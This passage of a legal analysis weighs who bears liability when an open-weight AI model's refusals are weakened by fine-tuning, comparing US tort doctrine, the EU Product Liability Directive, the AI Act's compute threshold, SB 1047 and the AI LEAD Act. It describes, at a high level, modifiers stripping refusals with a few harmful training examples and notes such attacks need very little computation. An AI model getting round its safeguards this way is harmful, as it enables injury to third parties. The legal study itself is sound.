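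The hub would also rely on Section 230, a federal law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the law shields website owners from liability for content that other people post but doesn't mention software in general. It is unclear whether a court would treat A's weights as user content, as the hub would argue, or as a product that the hub distributed, as P would argue. P's most sympathetic claim would be that the hub kept the copy online after learning that A had stripped its refusals. If Section 230 applies, it would probably defeat even that claim, because courts have generally refused to make its protection depend on notice.

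A company that runs A's copy on its own computers and sells access has a much weaker defense. It can see the requests, add a filter and stop the service, and its own system produces the answers. Someone who reposts A's file for free would probably face only a negligence claim.

Williams and colleagues leave open whether regulators should impose duties on hubs. A practical argument for some duty is that a hub can delete a file much more easily than P can find A. But copies may survive elsewhere, and a hub with hundreds of thousands of models can't test each one thoroughly.

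### Prevention, control and ability to pay

One principle assigns the largest share of responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, the judge in *Zuchowicz*, developed this idea as a law professor. Williams and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that regulators should begin with upstream developers, which are generally well resourced. They would require these developers to consider how others might modify a model and to add safeguards where feasible. Their proposal concerns regulation, but the reasoning also applies to damages. A developer can study a weakness once, while thousands of modifiers would each have to repeat the work, often with less information.

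Two approaches to AI legislation also tend to place responsibility on the original developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would judge a model's capability partly by what it can do after fine-tuning. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the silence of EU guidelines that the original provider remains responsible for smaller modifications.

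The principle helps P less than it first appears to, because Williams and colleagues concede that many upstream measures are impractical for open models, while A could have prevented the injury at no cost by leaving the refusals in place. D could have prevented the injury more cheaply only where it had a workable safeguard, such as filtering out specialized weapons material, or where a modifier like B couldn't have known about the danger without D's help.

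Zhang argues that the law should not treat fine-tuning as ordinary use because it is "capability reconfiguration", which changes a model's behavioral limits and risks. Zhang would assign liability according to the ability to control that change. Modifiers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, and an objective test would decide which new abilities they should have foreseen. They would also have to disclose risks and keep records, and there would be separate liability for training data.

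This approach is fair to D, which didn't choose B's lesson transcripts or A's harmful examples. The records would also help the pupil show what B had changed and tested. The approach's main weakness is that control is divided. A chose to remove the refusals, but D had already chosen how well they would be protected and what knowledge would remain without them. Henderson and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly exposes existing behavior, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the modifier alone. B controlled the training but didn't understand its effect on the refusals.

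A third approach bases liability on ability to pay. *Ind Supreme Court overturns Ind Ct App on very duty case*, a blog post about *Santelli*, sets out the argument that a careless business can insure against crimes it should have prevented. If the business also owes the criminal's share, the victim gets compensation and the business has a stronger reason to take care. This approach is attractive in P's case because P did nothing wrong and D could spread the cost among its customers.

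A company's wealth is a poor measure of its responsibility. A rich company could owe $10 million for a 1 percent share of the responsibility while a poorer one with the same design paid almost nothing. A developer that gives its model away may have no customers to share the cost, and in a large enough disaster even a rich developer couldn't pay. Ramakrishnan thinks liability after the event is not enough on its own for the most advanced models and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions beforehand.

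These principles are more compatible than they look. Prevention and control are good bases for setting each party's percentage of liability, because both concern what that party did or could have done. Ability to pay matters only afterward, in deciding whether P or D should bear a share that nobody can collect from A.

### Four kinds of modification

The shares in the table apply only if D is liable at all. They are estimates, since no court has yet divided fault in such a case. In the two malicious cases, the stranger would also bear a share, and D might have to pay more than its own share under joint liability or Section 14.

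| Modification | Likely division | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, without D's support | A bears most of the fault and D a small share | A deliberately defeated the refusals, and D had no proven way to make them durable. D's share would be larger if it could cheaply have filtered out the dangerous knowledge. |
| Malicious, with D's support | A still bears the most, but D's share is substantial | D published a recipe for removing refusals, or ran the training without checking A's data. |
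| Harmless, without D's support | B bears the larger share and D a substantial minority | B could have retested its tutor, but D knew more about how ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. |
| Harmless, with D's support | D bears about half or more | D's engineers chose the examples or reviewed the tutor, so D substantially participated in the design and could have kept the refusals in place. |

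## Statutes and bills that assign responsibility for modified models

Legislatures can settle some of these questions by statute before a court has to, including whether software is a product, when a change makes the modifier responsible, and who pays if A has no money. The European Union has passed such a statute, and two US senators have proposed one, the AI LEAD Act. Both shift responsibility to a modifier mainly for changes that the original developer did not permit or foresee. A developer that publishes weights usually permits fine-tuning and foresees its effects, so both could leave D with more responsibility than its lack of practical control would suggest.

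### When the European rules start to apply

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products. The new directive originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date to December 8, closing a one-day gap between the old and new rules.

D released its model in June 2026, so the old directive still governs it. That directive does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers any. The new Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so it could apply to B if B launches its tutor in 2027. To see how the new rules would treat all three parties, suppose that D publishes another version with the same weakness in Europe in January 2027.

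A directive takes effect through national laws, which many countries are late in passing, and a claimant generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for October 8, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that week that the law had passed. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. An Austrian claimant might therefore have to rely on the old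 statute for a while, although judges must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Software, information and free releases

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that this applies however the supplier delivers the software, and they list AI systems as an example. A European claimant therefore has less need for the analogies to electricity and aeronautical charts that P would use in an American court.

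D could still argue that the weights are information, which the recitals exclude, giving e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into a program. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the safety of AI, also distinguishes AI models from complete AI systems, and the recital names only systems. But the recital addresses the damage software can cause when it runs, and the weights largely determine what a chat program does. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, assume that the Directive covers models as well as systems. Even if a court disagreed about bare weights, they would probably be a component of B's tutor, because the Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

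The Directive exempts open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, because the recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier either charges for it or collects users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. Uploading software to an open repository does not by itself make it commercial, and releases by nonprofits usually fall outside the Directive. A university laboratory is therefore probably exempt, while a cloud company that gives away a model in order to rent out computers probably isn't, though the recitals do not discuss such indirect motives.

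A noncommercial developer could lose its exemption from strict liability if its license forbids removing the model's refusals. The recitals describe open-source licenses as giving everyone the freedom to change the software, and this ban restricts that freedom. The developer might have to choose between keeping the exemption and including a license term meant to discourage misuse.

If A reposts the altered model with no commercial purpose, the Directive doesn't cover A either, and P would have to sue A under national negligence law. B is a business, so it can't rely on this exemption. If B had built its tutor on a university's exempt model, B alone would be liable under the Directive for defects in that model.

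### Whether a removable refusal is a defect in Europe

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so P need not have used the model. Unlike Section 2(b) of the *Restatement*, the Directive does not make the claimant prove a reasonable alternative design. It says only that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Evidence of a workable safeguard would still help P, since people can reasonably expect more protection once a developer can provide it.

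The court must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product. Under the recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse resulting from a lapse of concentration or the way children behave. That helps the pupil, who did what a curious child might do with a tutor. B's fine-tuning was a use that D invited.

P's case is harder because A's retraining and the stranger's crime are unlike those examples. P's best reply is to cite another recital, which describes a product made defective by a vulnerability that a third party exploits. People who exploit vulnerabilities often break the law, so criminal acts can sometimes be relevant to defectiveness under the Directive. D would answer that A altered a copy A was free to download and did not break into anybody's system. It is uncertain whether a court would call weak refusals such a vulnerability.

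A warning would protect D less in Europe than it might in some American courts. According to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. D could still give modifiers instructions for testing whether refusals have weakened, and the court would consider those instructions when judging the product as a whole.

The lack of a proven remedy would not give D the state-of-the-art defense, because that defense applies when the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Researchers had described the weakness of refusals years before D's release. The state of research on tamper resistance therefore matters to what the public may expect, but it does not excuse a defect that the court has found. Member states can restrict the defense. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered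 products.

The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. This second presumption could help P show that a stronger safeguard would have stopped A, but it is less likely to help P show that the stranger used D's model, because the obstacle there is missing records rather than complexity.

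P must also have suffered a kind of harm the Directive covers, which means death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost savings to a scam written with A's copy would have to rely on national law.

### Fine-tuning within the developer's "control"

Under the Directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. D's license authorizes everyone to fine-tune the model. On a literal reading, B's fine-tuning is therefore within D's control, even though D has never heard of B and gave up control of the weights, in the ordinary sense, by publishing them.

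This reading would take away one of D's best defenses. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market, and D would argue that the model's refusals worked until B retrained it. The Directive withdraws that defense when the defect results from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The reading would not help B, which is a manufacturer anyway because it develops the tutor and sells it under its own name.

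D can answer with a recital on components, under which a manufacturer does not consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. The recital's example of real consent is an appliance maker that agrees to let another company supply updates for its product. A license open to everyone falls between these cases, because it expressly permits changes but does not approve any particular one. A court could reasonably hold that permission to fine-tune is not consent to every result. But the pupil can still rely on the literal reading, and nothing in the definition requires the manufacturer to know who is making the change.

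A ban on removing refusals would be more useful to D here than in New Jersey, where courts look mainly at what the manufacturer could foresee. The ban would put A's change outside D's control. It would help D little with B's fine-tuning, which the license allowed.

P and the pupil might also argue that D keeps control because the Directive defines control to include the ability to supply software updates. D can publish a better version but can't install it on other people's computers. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if the owner fails to install it, which seems to answer most of this argument.

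A change outside D's control makes the modifier a manufacturer only if it is substantial. Under the Directive, the threshold comes from product safety rules if they set one. If they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type, must increase or change the danger, and must not have been "foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment". A developer that honestly assessed the risks of an open-weight model would foresee that people will remove the refusals. Fewer changes could therefore count as substantial for a careful developer than for one that never thought about the problem. This creates an odd incentive to skip the assessment, although a developer that did so would look worse when the court considered whether its model was defective.

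### Components and the criminal acts of others

The pupil could also sue D as the maker of a defective component. D would be liable if a defect in its model made B's tutor defective, as under the American component-parts rule. D has a defense if the fault lies in the tutor's design or in instructions that B gave D. The defense would work if, for example, B had chosen a general model for young children and left out every filter. It would be weaker if D's model stopped refusing harmful requests after almost any harmless fine-tuning, because the tutor's design would not have caused that problem.

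B has a corresponding defense if the defect is in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defense suits a company that replaces a car's brakes and is then sued over the steering. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so B would struggle to identify an unaffected part, and B's training directly caused the loss of refusals.

If P does prove a defect that contributed to the injury, D's position in Europe is much worse than in most American states. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and under Article 13 the court may not reduce a company's liability because someone else's act contributed to the damage. D would owe all of P's $10 million loss in the earlier example, rather than the $1 million or $2 million it would owe under several liability. D could seek reimbursement from other companies liable under the Directive, but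 neither A nor the stranger is likely to be one of them.

To avoid this result, D would argue that the crime was the only legal cause of P's injury. Article 13 applies only if the defect and the other person's act both caused the damage, and the Directive leaves most questions of causation to national courts. But the Directive's example of a third party's act is someone exploiting a vulnerability, so a court could hardly hold that every deliberate wrong breaks the chain of causation.

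D's license can't limit what P or the pupil recovers. It can affect how the companies divide the cost only when a small software maker and a company that integrates its product agree that the company won't seek reimbursement from the maker. If D were a small firm, B could agree to bear the whole cost of the pupil's claim.

### The AI Act's one-third test

The AI Act has a separate test for when a modifier takes on regulatory duties. The business that develops a general-purpose model, which the Act calls the provider, must keep technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. Regulators oversee compliance with these duties, which do not by themselves entitle P to compensation.

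The European Commission's AI Office proposed that a modifier should count as a new provider if its changes used at least one third of the computation that went into training the original model. The Commission adopted a threshold of more than one third in guidelines issued in July 2025. The threshold spares most small companies from regulation. Computation is easy to measure, but it is a very weak indicator of whether a modifier has made a model dangerous.

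The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6NT

where N is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens that the model processes during training. If a modifier retrains all the weights, N is the same as in the original training, so the share of computation is simply the share of tokens. Suppose D trained its model on 15 trillion tokens. A would have to process about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. If A used ten harmful examples of 500 tokens each and went through them five times, A would process 25,000 tokens, which is one two-hundred-millionth of the required amount.

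Even a determined fine-tuning attack can be far too short to make the attacker a provider. The one on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so it would have had to be about 600 times longer.

Hacker and Holweg accept the threshold as a starting point but argue that a change requiring little computation can still transform a model's risks. They instead propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the change exceeds the threshold or if a structured review of its likely consequences reveals a major new risk. They would usually treat new standing instructions or a light fine-tune on ordinary data as insubstantial, but they would treat altering the weights to remove refusals as substantial, however little computation it took.

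This test classifies A sensibly but may miss B. A reviewer who read only B's lesson transcripts would see nothing alarming, because the danger came from how training affected the model's refusals, not from the content of the data. Hacker and Holweg recognize that even small fine-tunes can change a model's behavior unexpectedly. To catch B's mistake, the reviewer would have to run the same safety tests on the model before and after fine-tuning, which they recommend elsewhere in the article.

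They also want the AI Act and the Directive to use the same idea of substantial modification, so that a new provider would be a new manufacturer as well. The choice of test would then matter for compensation. If a court borrowed the one-third threshold, hardly any modifier would become a manufacturer by fine-tuning alone. Under the scanning test, many more would, at least if their changes were outside the original developer's control.

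Hacker and Holweg's method of dividing liability, which compares the original and modified models, is less convincing. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, its modifier alone would be liable. If both models produce it often enough, the original developer would be liable, and if the developer and modifier both contributed to the harm, they could be jointly liable. D's released model refused the dangerous requests, so this comparison would nearly always clear D. But P complains that the refusals were too easy to remove, which a test of the unmodified model can't measure. A fairer comparison would apply the same fine-tuning to D's model and to a more durable one. Hacker and Holweg also say that liability can extend to failing to guard against foreseeable alteration, which fits this comparison better than their own.

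### The dispute over a new European liability law

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims, such as negligence, easier to win, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hacker and Holweg criticize the withdrawal because claimants under national law often still have to prove how each company in a complicated chain was careless. P would face that problem in a claim against A, or in any claim for purely financial loss.

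In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving such rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new legislation, while Arba Kokalari of the center-right said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. One Green member also wanted the new law to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the withdrawn proposal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies that build an AI product.

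Kokalari's argument does not solve P's problem. The AI Act imposes duties on developers, and under some national laws a breach could support a claim for damages, but the Act has no rule for dividing the cost of an injury between A and D. New fault-based rules would help most if they gave claimants access to modifiers' training records, though they would not make an anonymous modifier easier to find.

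### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to assign responsibility for modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. For a model trained with the minimum 10²⁶ calculations, the fine-tuning threshold is 30 percent of the original computation, close to the EU's one third.

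Under the European guidelines, someone whose modification falls below the threshold does not become a provider. SB 1047 would also have left the original developer partly responsible for the modified model, which it called a "covered model derivative". The developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or enable a disaster, and to consider in its safety plan how people might modify the model after training. If D's model was large enough, D would therefore have been partly responsible for A's copy.

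The bill would not have helped P or the pupil directly, because it concerned "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. Newsom objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That criticism also applies to using computation as a test for modifiers, since some of the most harmful changes are among those that take the least computation.

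### The AI LEAD Act's requirement of a safer design

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the bill in 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would settle several arguments that D could raise under state law. It classifies AI systems as products and defines them broadly enough to include software and "data systems", so weights probably qualify. It also defines a model's design to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing and even unexpected skills. This would largely answer Ramakrishnan's objection that developers discover a model's weights instead of designing them.

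The bill has no exemption for open-source or noncommercial developers. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for personal or commercial use, or for use by others. A hobbyist could therefore be liable under the bill, as could a university laboratory that is probably not liable under the European Directive.

For claims of careless design against a developer, the bill copies the *Restatement*'s requirement of a reasonable alternative design almost word for word, with an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. P would therefore need the same evidence about filtering or hardened refusals as in an ordinary American design case.

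The bill's wording may let P avoid this requirement. The bill has a separate strict liability claim for products in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use or misuse them in a foreseeable way. The section on alternative designs refers only to the claim for careless design, so P could argue that strict liability does not require an alternative design. D would reply that the same section also refers to products that are "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", and that it would make little sense to demand more proof for negligence than for strict liability. The sponsors seem more likely to have intended D's reading, but the text does not state it clearly.

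### Why ordinary fine-tuning may stay with D

A deployer (someone who uses or operates an AI system) becomes liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use and that "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer". The quoted phrase most naturally means that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated the change.

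B's fine-tuning fails this test because D's license authorized it, even though B turned a general chat model into a children's tutor and D knew nothing about B's plans. Under the bill, a use the developer intended is also neither a modification nor a misuse. If the developer has not specified an intended use, the court infers one from the target market and "manner of distribution". Publishing weights together with fine-tuning software is strong evidence that the developer intended fine-tuning.

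**A's removal of the refusals** may also fail to meet the definition. D could make the change unauthorized by forbidding it in the license, but D would still have anticipated it, as everyone in the field does. D would prefer to read the definition as covering any change that was either unauthorized or unanticipated. The wording is just loose enough to permit that reading, but the reading would make the modifier responsible for many ordinary and predictable changes.

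A might still be liable under another rule, which covers deployers who intentionally misuse a system contrary to its intended use and thereby proximately cause harm. The rule fits the stranger better, because the stranger used the model to hurt P. P would recover little from either of them if they have no money.

Even a change that met the definition would give D only limited protection. The bill relieves a developer of strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. P would argue that A's change was not the sole cause, because the dangerous knowledge came from D's pretraining and D chose weak protection for the model's refusals. The exception also does not cover claims that D designed the model carelessly.

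The definition is sensibly meant to keep a company from disowning the foreseeable results when it tells customers to adapt its product and knows how they will do so. But the bill favors B too much. The court must dismiss a deployer from the federal case if the developer is present and able to pay, unless the deployer is liable for a substantial modification or intentional misuse. B could therefore leave the lawsuit even though it was the only company that knew its users were children and could easily have retested the tutor. The pupil might still sue B for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

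A better definition would depend partly on what the modifier knew. Congress could make a deployer responsible for an authorized change if the deployer knew or should have known that the change weakened a safeguard, but released the product without testing it. D would remain responsible for needlessly fragile refusals, and B would have a reason to check them.

If D is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the bill would let the pupil hold B liable to the same extent as D, including for faults in D's original design. That could matter a great deal to American companies that build on foreign open-weight models. The bill tries to reduce the problem by making foreign developers appoint an agent in the United States before they release a system there. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would let the attorney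 general ask a court to stop a developer that failed to do so. Such an order would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

Unlike the European Directive, the bill would cover D's June 2026 model, because it applies to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the developer's conduct and the injury came earlier. D would have had no chance to adjust its license or safeguards to the new rules, and it would probably challenge this part of the bill in court.

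The bill is least clear about how to divide damages. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording mixes joint and several liability with several liability. On P's $10 million judgment, D could owe the full $10 million under the first rule or $2 million under the second.
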